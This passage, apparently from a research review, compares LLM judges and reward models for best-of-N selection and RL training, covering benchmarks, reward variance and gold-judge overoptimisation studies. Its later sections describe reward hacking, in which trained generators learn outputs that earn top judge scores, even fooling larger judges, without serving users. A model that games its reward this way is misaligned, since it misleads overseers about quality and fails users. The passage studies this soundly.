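A finer scale would probably help little. In a simulation by Landesberg, a judge recovered 57.6% of the headroom with a continuous scale, 54.9% with 20 different scores, and only 40.8% with five. The problem is that real judges give most answers one of a few scores. In the sample that Sood examined, GPT-4.1-nano gave 61% of the answers exactly 85 out of 100.

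On 500 prompts, scoring each answer five times and averaging the scores cut ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%. But the share of correct choices rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, which is within the margin of error. In most of those ties, the judge apparently had no strong preference that repeated scoring could reveal. In another small test, asking the judge to think step by step lowered accuracy from 39% to 35%, even though the judge wrote almost 50 times as many tokens.

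Recalibration is the clearest example of a judge's benchmark score improving without better selection. It converts the judge's scores to the scale of the labels, using a curve that never reverses their order. Across the five judges, this raised the overall correlation by 23% on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 points. Because the curve preserves order, it can change which candidate scores highest only by creating or breaking ties. When the conversion also accounted for answer length, recovery rose by 2.6 points, but agreement with the labels on untied pairs fell by 3.7 points.

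A developer might instead keep the weak judge and send only doubtful prompts to a stronger one. The difference between the judge's top two scores is almost useless for finding those prompts, because it is nearly always zero. Landesberg got better results by asking the judge for a range with a 95% chance of containing the right score. Sending the quarter of prompts with the widest ranges to a perfect selector captured 26% of the possible improvement over sending a random quarter. Choosing the quarter by score difference captured only 5%. A stronger judge would gain less than a perfect selector.

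### The case for benchmarks: RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. In most of the benchmark, a reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which reduces the risk that a reward model does well because its training data included the test. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

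The researchers then had 113 reward models select from answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT. It wrote 16 candidates for each prompt in seven test sets, which covered maths, code, factual recall, reasoning and instruction following. The researchers scored the answers each reward model selected. Across the reward models, the average score on the seven tests had a correlation of 0.87 with the average score on RewardBench 2.

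The benchmark has six domains, and they differ in how well they predict selection:

| Domain | What the reward model has to do | Relation to best-of-16 results |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Spot invented facts and other basic errors | Highest correlation of the six |
| Maths | Recognise the correct solution | Especially strong for maths and code |
| Precise instruction following | Check a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Weaker for IFEval, the instruction-following test |
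| Safety | Tell when to help and when to refuse | No special link reported |
| Focus | Prefer an answer that stays on the question | Lower |
| Ties | Score all correct answers above all wrong ones, without favouring one correct answer | Lower |

Factuality may predict so well because wrong facts spoil answers in many subjects. Focus and Ties test skills that none of the seven test sets directly measures, so their lower correlations don't show that those skills are useless. PopQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts, and IFEval were harder to predict. Both also correlate weakly with the other test sets.

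The score in the domain closest to the task therefore matters as well as the average. Skywork-Reward-V2, with 8 billion parameters, had the highest average at 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5% and many models several times its size, including 70-billion-parameter reward models. In maths, however, Gemini scored 89.8% and Skywork 77.6%. Size did help within model families. The 3-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 averaged 74.7%, almost ten points below the 8-billion-parameter version.

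#### The same scores predict training less well

Malik and colleagues also used 17 of the reward models to train the generator with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that makes high-reward answers more likely. For this use, benchmark scores separated poor reward models from decent ones but were little help in ranking the decent ones. The generator averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained without a separate reward model.

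Some reward models with higher benchmark scores gave much worse results. The main reason seems to be the model that each reward model was built from. The generator was a Tulu model, and reward models built from Llama-Instruct often failed to improve it, although Tulu and Llama-Instruct both derive from the same Llama base model. Performance also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The researchers advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using that reward model directly.

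Best-of-N results didn't show this dependence on lineage. A reward model that selects well among a fixed generator's answers may therefore be a bad choice for training that generator.

### Benchmarks for personal and cultural preferences

The benchmark RMB had already used a format like RewardBench 2's, with one winner and several losers per prompt. Two later benchmarks test narrower kinds of quality and differ widely in how well they predict selection.

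Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built 2,830 pairs of answers to questions from real users. Both answers in a pair are of good general quality, but only one meets that user's particular wishes. To see whether accuracy on these pairs predicts selection, the researchers had six reward models choose among 16 answers from a small generator. A 32-billion-parameter model then graded the chosen answers against the user's wishes. These are averages over three subjects:

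| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Grade of selected answers |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 |
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 |
| Skywork-V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 |
| Skywork-V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 |

A single answer from the generator averaged 0.136, so every reward model helped. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.26, compared with 0.37 when the researchers used the reward models for PPO training instead. Two older sets of personalised comparisons were even weaker predictors, with rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

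Six models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' description of their benchmark as a faithful predictor. If the two rankings were unrelated, a rank correlation of at least 0.26 would turn up about a third of the time. The margins of error they report, about 3 points, apply to each model's accuracy on the pairs and don't account for the small number of models. The result also depends heavily on one model, InternLM2 1.8B, which was barely better than guessing on the pairs but came second at selection. Without it, the rank correlation would be 0.70.

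Larger judges didn't select better either. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model selected worst of all, and the three Skywork models selected almost equally well. The task is unusual, though, because the reward models had no access to the user's history or wishes, and extra size can't supply that information.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) got much more encouraging results in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. Their benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 prompts about ten cultures, each in a relevant language, and the judge must pick the one culturally appropriate answer out of four. They had 20 reward models choose among 16 candidates on three other multilingual tests. The models' ranking on CARB had a strong positive correlation with the quality of the answers they selected. Their ranking on M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench into other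 languages, correlated only weakly with it. The translated general questions apparently didn't test the knowledge the reward models needed here.

CARB also predicted training results. Across 17 reward models, its scores explained over 60% of the variance in the trained models' performance, while M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%. This link is stronger than the one Malik and colleagues found with the same starting model, so a benchmark can sometimes predict training results if it closely matches the task. GPT-4o graded two of the three tests and helped write and check the benchmark, which may have made the match closer than it would be with human graders.

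### Ranking many judges and predicting one judge's gain

The results of RewardBench 2 and Landesberg's audit are compatible because they measure different things. The correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models measures whether those that score higher on the benchmark also tend to select better answers, not how much any of them improves the answers. The correlation would be the same if every reward model recovered half as much of the headroom.

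For Landesberg's five judges, the overall correlation greatly overstates how well most of them select, but it ranks all five in the correct order of recovery. Across the five, the correlation between the two measures is 0.97. Judges that were good at recognising which prompts get good answers also tended to be good at telling apart the answers to a single prompt. A flawed measure can therefore rank judges well when they differ enough.

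Ranking gets harder as the judges get closer in quality. Malik and colleagues deliberately included reward models with a wide range of scores. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, restricting the comparison to models whose scores vary k times as much as the full set changes the correlation from r to

$$r' = \frac{r\,k}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2k^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.87 across the full set of models drops to 0.51 in a group with a third of the spread. Under the bell-curve assumption, the benchmark would put two random models in the right order about 84% of the time in the full set, but 67% of the time in the narrower group. Most users choose from such a narrow group because they rule out the worst models. Of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, 15 scored between 72.5% and 77.7%. A difference of a point or two between them is weak evidence of which will select better.

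How well a judge selects also depends on the candidates. Landesberg also scored answers from RewardBench 2 and from a set of maths problems, with four candidates per prompt. Recovery was 86.7% on the RewardBench 2 answers, where the judge found the one good answer about 90% of the time, but only 31.8% on the maths answers. The reward models in the study by Malik and colleagues also give continuous scores, so ties affect their results less than those of a prompted judge that gives most answers an 85.

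A benchmark is therefore useful for cutting a long list of judges to a few, especially if its domain is close to the task. To find out how much a judge will help, the user has to sample answers from the actual generator, have someone label them and calculate the recovery. In Landesberg's data, labels for about 500 prompts gave a recovery estimate of 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 29%. That is precise enough to tell a weak judge from a good one, but halving the margin of error would take about 2,000 prompts.

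## Judge quality and the results of training

Selection requires many judge calls for every prompt a user sends. A developer can instead make those calls once, train the generator on the judge's scores, and then generate a single answer per prompt. But training uses the scores differently, so the best judge for selection may not be the best one for training.

### Training on the best and worst candidates

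Wu and colleagues tried this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), pairing the judge's highest-scoring candidate y⁺ with its lowest-scoring one, y⁻. Training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the generator assigns to an answer, π_ref is the probability that a fixed reference copy assigns to it, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from that copy. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more likely relative to y⁻. The scores only determine which answers become y⁺ and y⁻, so scores of 5 and 1 have the same effect as scores of 3.1 and 3.0.

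The generators were Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which the researchers had first fine-tuned on 3,000 example conversations. Three rounds of DPO followed, each with 3,000 new prompts and with candidates from the latest version of the generator. Prometheus-2-7B was the judge throughout. AlpacaEval scores are win rates against GPT-4:

| Generator | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
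|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO, greedy | 5.18% | 8.24% | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| Before DPO, consensus selection | 9.99% | 13.6% | 5.78 | 6.31 |
| Fine-tuned on 12,000 examples, no DPO | 6.35% | 9.40% | 5.55 | 6.26 |
| After DPO on best-of-N pairs, greedy | 6.40% | 12.8% | 5.88 | 6.56 |
| After DPO on consensus pairs, greedy | 8.86% | 15.3% | 6.14 | 6.75 |

After training on consensus pairs, the 13-billion-parameter model's greedy answers beat the answers that consensus selection had picked from 30 candidates before training. The 7-billion-parameter model's did so on MT-Bench but not on AlpacaEval. Training on consensus pairs also beat training on best-of-N pairs, and its lead grew over repeated rounds. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the lead on AlpacaEval was half a point after one round (10.8% against 10.3%) and 2.5 points after three.

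The volunteers who clearly preferred the consensus-trained 13-billion-parameter model to its untrained version also preferred the one trained on best-of-N pairs, but by a smaller margin (20 wins to 7). Some of the MT-Bench gain may come from longer answers, since consensus training increased their length in every round, but the AlpacaEval win rates correct for length.

The low-scoring answers were important for training. When the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model only on the consensus winners, it reached 6.48% on AlpacaEval after three rounds, compared with 8.86% for DPO, which also trains on the low-scoring answers. A judge for this kind of training therefore has to recognise bad answers as well as good ones, whereas selection depends only on which answer ranks first.

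#### How much the judge mattered

Wu and colleagues did not train models with a small and a large judge from the same family, so their forecast about better judges rests only on their selection results. They trained Llama-3-8B with two judges of similar size, and its MT-Bench score rose from 6.70 to 7.55 with Prometheus-2-7B and to 7.52 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The similar scores are unsurprising because the two judges had also produced equal average gains in consensus selection.

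Consensus selection with ROUGE, a much cruder judge that only counts shared words, had achieved over a third of Prometheus's gain at selection time but achieved almost nothing in training. The 13-billion-parameter model went from 8.24% on AlpacaEval to 9.01% after two rounds and back to 8.31% after three. (These figures assume that two columns of the published results were swapped, as they appear to be.) Judge quality clearly matters for training at this extreme, but the difference between ROUGE and Prometheus is much larger than the difference between Prometheus and a slightly weaker language model.

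### Why an accurate judge can teach slowly

In reinforcement learning, the sizes of the scores matter too. The usual objective is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$E[r(y)] - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL is a measure of how far the generator's distribution has moved, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how quickly training raises true quality under this objective. They describe a reward model by its accuracy on pairs of outputs and by its *reward variance*, which measures how far apart it scores the outputs that the generator is likely to write for one prompt:

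$$\text{Var}(r) = E\left[(r(y)-E[r(y)])^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}E\left[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\right]$$

where y and y′ are two independent outputs. Accuracy depends only on which output scores higher, and variance only on the size of the gap.

In the simplest case, each output has its own adjustable number, or logit, which determines its probability. Leaving out the penalty, a training step changes an output's logit in proportion to

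$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-E[r(y)]\bigr)$$

If all the likely outputs have nearly the same reward, every one of these changes is close to zero. The objective is then almost flat around the starting model, even if the tiny differences in reward rank the outputs correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise expected quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. They also show that the higher derivatives shrink along with the slope, which rules out a flat start followed by a sudden acceleration.

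A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore take arbitrarily long to raise true quality, while one that gets nearly every pair wrong can raise it quickly. The fast one gives a single good output a reward of 1 and all the others rewards near zero, in the wrong order. Razin and colleagues prove this for generators with a separate logit for each output and for exact gradients, which real training can only estimate from samples. They also stress that accuracy itself does not slow training, since at almost any level of accuracy some reward models raise true quality quickly and others slowly.

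#### An example with three outputs

Suppose a generator writes outputs A, B and C equally often. The flat reward model orders them correctly but scores them almost the same, while the spread-out one swaps B and C:

| Output | True quality | Flat reward model | Spread-out reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

The generator's average quality starts at 0.5. These are the gains from one training step of size 1, with no penalty, and from best-of-2 selection:

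| Measure | Flat | Spread-out |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.00007 | 0.127 |
| Gain from one training step | 0.001 | 0.041 |
| Gain from best-of-2 selection | 0.22 | 0.11 |

Learning is about 37 times as fast in the first training step with the less accurate reward model, but that model does only half as well at selection. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect selection, because the winner depends only on the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, because it ranks the candidates in order of true quality and so gives the best one the highest score.

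### How much reward variance matters in practice

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a method called RLOO. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a proxy for true quality. They trained five other reward models on ArmoRM's preferences between pairs of outputs, varying the mix of pairs written by Pythia and pairs written by other models. They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's rewards by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which doesn't change the ranking of outputs for each prompt.

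| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% Pythia pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken rewards | 0.111 | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |

The shrunken version of ArmoRM raised true quality more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Across the first six reward models, the gain in true quality after half a pass through the training prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

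These correlations make accuracy look less useful than it probably is. The five trained reward models rank the same by accuracy on Pythia's outputs as by variance, so they don't show which of the two matters more. The negative correlation for accuracy comes entirely from the sixth model, which the researchers designed to make the generator learn slowly. In three repetitions with a 1-billion-parameter generator, variance also correlated less strongly with the gain in true quality (0.41, 0.26 and 0.39).

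The result for the unmodified ArmoRM is more persuasive. At first, training on one of the less accurate reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself, but that advantage did not last. Accuracy matters more the longer training runs, because gains from the imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and training on them sometimes began to reduce true quality.

A reward model with high variance is also of little use if it is inaccurate. Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and the lowest accuracy on the generators' own outputs. Training Pythia-1B with it produced the largest rise in the reward used for training (0.47) but the smallest rise in true quality (0.11, against 0.18 for the best of the four).

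No reward model was best for every generator. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, was best for one of the three 1-billion-parameter generators, and smaller ones were best for the other two. The theory predicts this, because the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one generator's likely outputs and nearly equal scores to another's. RewardBench 2 had likewise found that a reward model's lineage affected training but not selection.

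### Whether standardising the rewards removes the problem

Many developers now use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and standardises their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The generator learns from A instead of r. Multiplying all the rewards in a group by 0.001 also multiplies their standard deviation by 0.001, so A stays the same. In the three-output example, one step on standardised rewards gains 0.13 with the flat reward model and 0.12 with the spread-out one, so the flat model, which is the accurate one, is slightly ahead again. In groups of two answers, the standardised rewards are equal and opposite unless the answers tie, and only the order of the two rewards matters.

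GRPO should therefore undo the artificial shrinking in the sixth reward model, but Razin and colleagues didn't test this and used GRPO only with the four public reward models. For Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest gain in true quality. For the two Llama generators, all four reward models produced similar gains. These results are consistent with variance mattering less under GRPO, but four reward models are too few to establish this.

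Standardising scores can't add information they lack, so the generator still learns nothing from a group of tied answers. If the scores differ slightly for irrelevant reasons, such as a turn of phrase, dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes those differences affect training as much as real differences in quality would. Razin and colleagues found that multiplying all rewards by a constant did not change their results, and they warn that this amplifies noise in the estimated gradient. The flat model in the example avoids this problem because its tiny differences always favour the better answer, which is unlikely for a real judge.

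#### A larger judge that trained a worse generator

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came across what may be a case of this. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on science questions, each with a list of weighted criteria, and changed only the judge. Most of the judges were *probes*, small classifiers that predict from a language model's internal activations whether an answer meets a criterion. GPT-4o graded the trained generators on 100 questions. Agreement here is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria:

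| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o's labels | Trained generator's score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3-1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Qwen3-8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Training with the most accurate judge, the 8-billion-parameter probe, produced the worst generator. Training with written verdicts produced a better one, although those verdicts agreed with GPT-4o far less often. Xie and colleagues looked at eight groups of answers from late in each run and found that the 8-billion probe gave nearly the same reward to every answer within a group, while the 1.7-billion probe still scored them differently.

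They offer this as a possible explanation, but the constant rewards could be a result of training rather than the reason it went badly, because each generator had by that stage been trained for 800 steps to score well with its own judge. Razin and colleagues' theory concerns the variance at the start of training. Each judge also had only one training run. The 95% intervals for the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter probes barely overlap (0.573–0.708 and 0.432–0.575), but they account only for the choice of test questions, not for variation between runs.

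Test results can vary substantially between repeated runs of the same training. *SeekJudge* (2026) compares rewards for training agents that operate a computer, and test success across its repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Its specialised judge beat a rule-based reward by 3.3 points, but establishing this required averaging over six combinations of model and domain.

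### Other experiments that change only the judge

The clearest benefit from judge size is that larger judges do less damage. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 generators on grade-school maths with GRPO. The judges saw no reference answers. These are the results for judges from one family, as the share of 200 new problems that the generator's greedy answers got right after 150 steps:

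| Reward | 0.5B generator | 1.5B generator |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B judge | 9% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B judge | 25% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 33% | 61% |
| Answer key | 32% | 65% |

Accuracy after training rose with each increase in judge size, but even the 7-billion-parameter judge only kept the generator at its starting accuracy. That judge scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one 87–89% of the time, so it wasn't a poor judge by the usual measure. Training the smaller generator with the answer key also brought no clear gain, so the judge can't be the only reason accuracy didn't improve. For the larger generator, training with the answer key raised accuracy by 5.4 points in a separate test on 500 problems.

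The measured gain from training depends heavily on the baseline. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter generator's random samples were right 23 points more often, but its greedy answers improved by only 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Training had mostly made the random samples resemble the greedy answers, so a study that measured only random samples would have reported a large gain.

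With stronger judges and explicit criteria, size seems to matter less. *QUBRIC* (2026) kept the prompts, criteria and starting model fixed and trained generators with rewards from a 32-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-235B or Claude Sonnet. All three judges improved the generator substantially, and the trained generators were of comparable quality. Qwen3-235B produced slightly fewer groups in which every answer passed or every answer failed, which should help GRPO. Sonnet rewarded longer answers, and the generator trained with it reached the length limit more often. Detailed criteria leave less for the judge to work out, so this result may not apply to judges that have only the question and the answer.

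Fitting the judge to the generator may help more than making the judge larger. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on a vision-language model's own answers selected better answers than a general 27-billion-parameter judge on 12 of 14 datasets. That comparison measured selection, but Razin and colleagues also found that reward models trained on more of Pythia's own outputs had higher accuracy on those outputs and higher variance.

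Most of these experiments used a judge larger than the generator, so part of the gain could be due to knowledge transferred from a strong model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), where a 27-billion-parameter judge trained a 1.7-billion-parameter generator on maths, acknowledges that it can't rule this out. The Llama-3-8B result from Wu and colleagues is a partial counterexample, because the judge raised the generator's score by 0.82 points despite being the same size. However, that judge had been through Meta's full instruction training, and the generator had not.

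## Optimising against a judge when a stronger judge stands in for true quality

Finding out whether a judge's scores still track quality after heavy selection or a long training run takes a great many trusted ratings, and human ratings are expensive. Researchers therefore often let a stronger model, the *gold judge*, stand in for people. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. The gold judge labels a large set of answers, either with scores or by picking the better of two.
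2. Smaller judges learn to predict those labels.
3. The researchers optimise a generator's outputs against one of the smaller judges, through best-of-N selection or training.
4. The gold judge scores the results.

The gold judge's scores count as the truth, so any disagreement with them counts as the smaller judge's error. *Overoptimisation* occurs when the smaller judge's score keeps rising while the gold score falls. *Reward hacking* occurs when a trained generator gets high scores by exploiting systematic mistakes in its judge. Both are cases of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

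### The rise and fall of quality under best-of-N

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, set the pattern for these experiments. Its gold judge was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the candidates, up to 60,000 per prompt.

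They measured the strength of selection by the KL distance from the generator's own distribution. For best-of-N,

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

It grows slowly, from 0.6 with 4 candidates to 2.4 with 30, 5.9 with 1,000 and 10.0 with 60,000. With d as the square root of KL, the gain in the gold score over a random candidate followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that rate. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β, and then falls. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

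Larger reward models had a smaller β, which fell roughly in line with the logarithm of their size. To see what this is worth, take two reward models with invented coefficients. Both have an α of 1, but the larger one has a β of 0.16 instead of 0.20:

| Candidates | Gain with β = 0.20 | Gain with β = 0.16 | Advantage of the lower β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 4% |
| 30 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 9% |
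| 1,000 | 1.25 | 1.49 | 19% |
| 60,000 | 1.16 | 1.56 | 34% |

The lower β raises the peak by a quarter and moves it from about 1,400 candidates to about 47,000. A user who samples 30 candidates would hardly notice most of this benefit. (In the experiment, α also changed with size under best-of-N, so real reward models could differ more at small N.)

Larger reward models therefore reached higher gold scores and tolerated more selection, but the gold score still peaked with every one of them. Whenever β is above zero, enough selection lowers the gold score. Similarly, the earlier number-line model has a finite best number of samples when the judge's target is far enough off.

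Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall, because in the bell-curve model it only makes the gain smaller. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. On this reading, the falling β means larger reward models make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar answers.

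Size also couldn't make up for a lack of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, while training on 8,000 different ones helped a lot.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-N experiment in 2026 with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 candidates. For each amount of training data, they found the highest gold score that any number of candidates reached. This peak score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, as their theory predicts, although a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model. The trend held when random noise flipped a third of the labels. The theory also implies that the best number of candidates grows roughly in proportion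 to the number of relevant comparisons used to train the judge.

### Larger judges delayed reward hacking in training

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same design with more recent models and with training instead of selection. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 of those scores. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training three generators (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

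Non-reasoning judges gave a score straight away, and reasoning judges first wrote out their thinking. Every run with a non-reasoning judge, at all four sizes, ended in severe reward hacking. Most generators eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores fell. A larger judge generally delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern in a study whose smallest models were thousands of times smaller. In both cases, the larger model helps a developer who stops in time, but knowing when to stop takes a second measure of quality.

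The curve was very different with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster, and stayed high.

#### Agreement with the gold judge did not predict the outcome

Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers before using it for training. The scale runs up to 100 for perfect agreement, with 0 for chance:

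| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold scores of the trained generators |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on the gold judge's scores | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning too | 85.9 | High at the end |
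| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning too | 89.3 | High at the end |

The 14-billion-parameter judge scored 87.8 on agreement and the 4-billion one 85.9, so anyone choosing by agreement would have preferred the larger judge. Giving the larger judge a list of criteria for each prompt raised its agreement to 89.7, the highest in the table, but training against it still ended in reward hacking.

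Reasoning before scoring wasn't enough by itself either. Generators trained with the 8-billion-parameter judge at 86.0, which also reasoned, did about as badly as those trained with non-reasoning judges. That judge had learned which scores were right by trial and error, without seeing how the gold judge reached them. Size still seems to matter among reasoning judges, because generators trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter one reached a higher peak score than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart but didn't sustain high scores.

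How much the judge reasoned made a difference as well. The researchers trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on longer or shorter reasoning from the gold judge:

| Reasoning effort | Average length of the reasoning | Agreement with the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 |

Generators trained with the low-effort judge showed the worst reward hacking of the three. The medium-effort judge produced better generators, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they were worse than those trained with the high-effort judge. Agreement and effort rise together here, so this comparison can't separate their effects. However, the medium-effort judge also produced better generators than the judge that never saw the gold judge's reasoning, although the two judges have the same size and agreement (86.0).

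The high gold scores were misleading, because the high-scoring models had learned to write outputs that score well with judges without serving the user. These outputs also scored well with a different judge, GPT-4.1, on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The effect was stronger in the Llama model than in the two Qwen-based generators.

In the table, the reasoning judges seemed to prevent reward hacking, but at least the Llama model had learned to exploit a weakness that the small judge and the gold judge shared. Training against a 4-billion-parameter judge was enough to lead an 8-billion-parameter generator to outputs that a 120-billion-parameter judge wrongly approved. The small judge may have picked up some of the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards by learning from its reasoning, though the experiment didn't test this.

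### The opposite result for reasoning judges

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran a similar experiment on creative writing and found that judges without reasoning were usually better for training a generator. They trained their gold judge, Qwen3-32B, on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair had received more votes. It picked the higher-voted story in 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on its choices. A generator wrote two stories for each prompt, a smaller judge picked one, and the generator was trained on these fresh pairs with DPO.

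The two studies largely agree about the effect of size among non-reasoning judges. With a 4-billion-parameter generator, judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to gold Elo ratings of 1,467, 1,513 and 1,630, averaged over the five best stages of each run. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the generator from the 14-billion judge's run to the one from the 4-billion judge's run about 72% of the time. Making the judge larger than the generator therefore still helped. In a formula that Raychev and colleagues fitted to these runs, doubling the judge's size adds 136 points and doubling the generator's adds 176. The formula summarises only a few runs, so it is a weak basis for forecasts.

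The gain from size was less consistent for reasoning judges. The 8-billion-parameter judge led to a rating of 1,488, and the 14-billion-parameter judge led to 1,437.

The reasoning judges predicted the gold judge's choices better at every size, but the generators trained with them were worse in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average deficit was 107 points. One 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge became less useful with more training. Its accuracy rose from 79.2% partway through training to 82.3% at the end, but the generator trained with the earlier version was better.

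#### How the two studies might fit together

The conflict with Liu and colleagues is smaller than it looks. In the creative-writing study, reasoning judges learned only from whether their final choice was right, because the gold judge wrote no reasoning for them to copy. Reasoning judges trained that way also did badly in the experiment with gpt-oss-120b.

Similarity between the gold judge and the training judges could also explain both results. The gold judge that reasons gave the highest scores to generators trained by reasoning judges, and the gold judge that answers directly usually gave higher scores to generators trained by judges that answer directly. Graders that share a selector's preferences can inflate its apparent gains, and the same could have happened here. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility and say their data can't test it.

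In their one small check, a different and larger model, Qwen3-235B, compared stories from the two kinds of training on 80 prompts. It preferred the generator trained with the non-reasoning judge 42 times (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%), so the check neither confirms nor refutes the gold judge's clear preference.

### What a gold judge can and can't show

A gold judge can rate every stage of dozens of training runs, allowing comparisons that would otherwise cost far too much. Because all the small judges learn from the same labels, differences between them don't come from different human raters.

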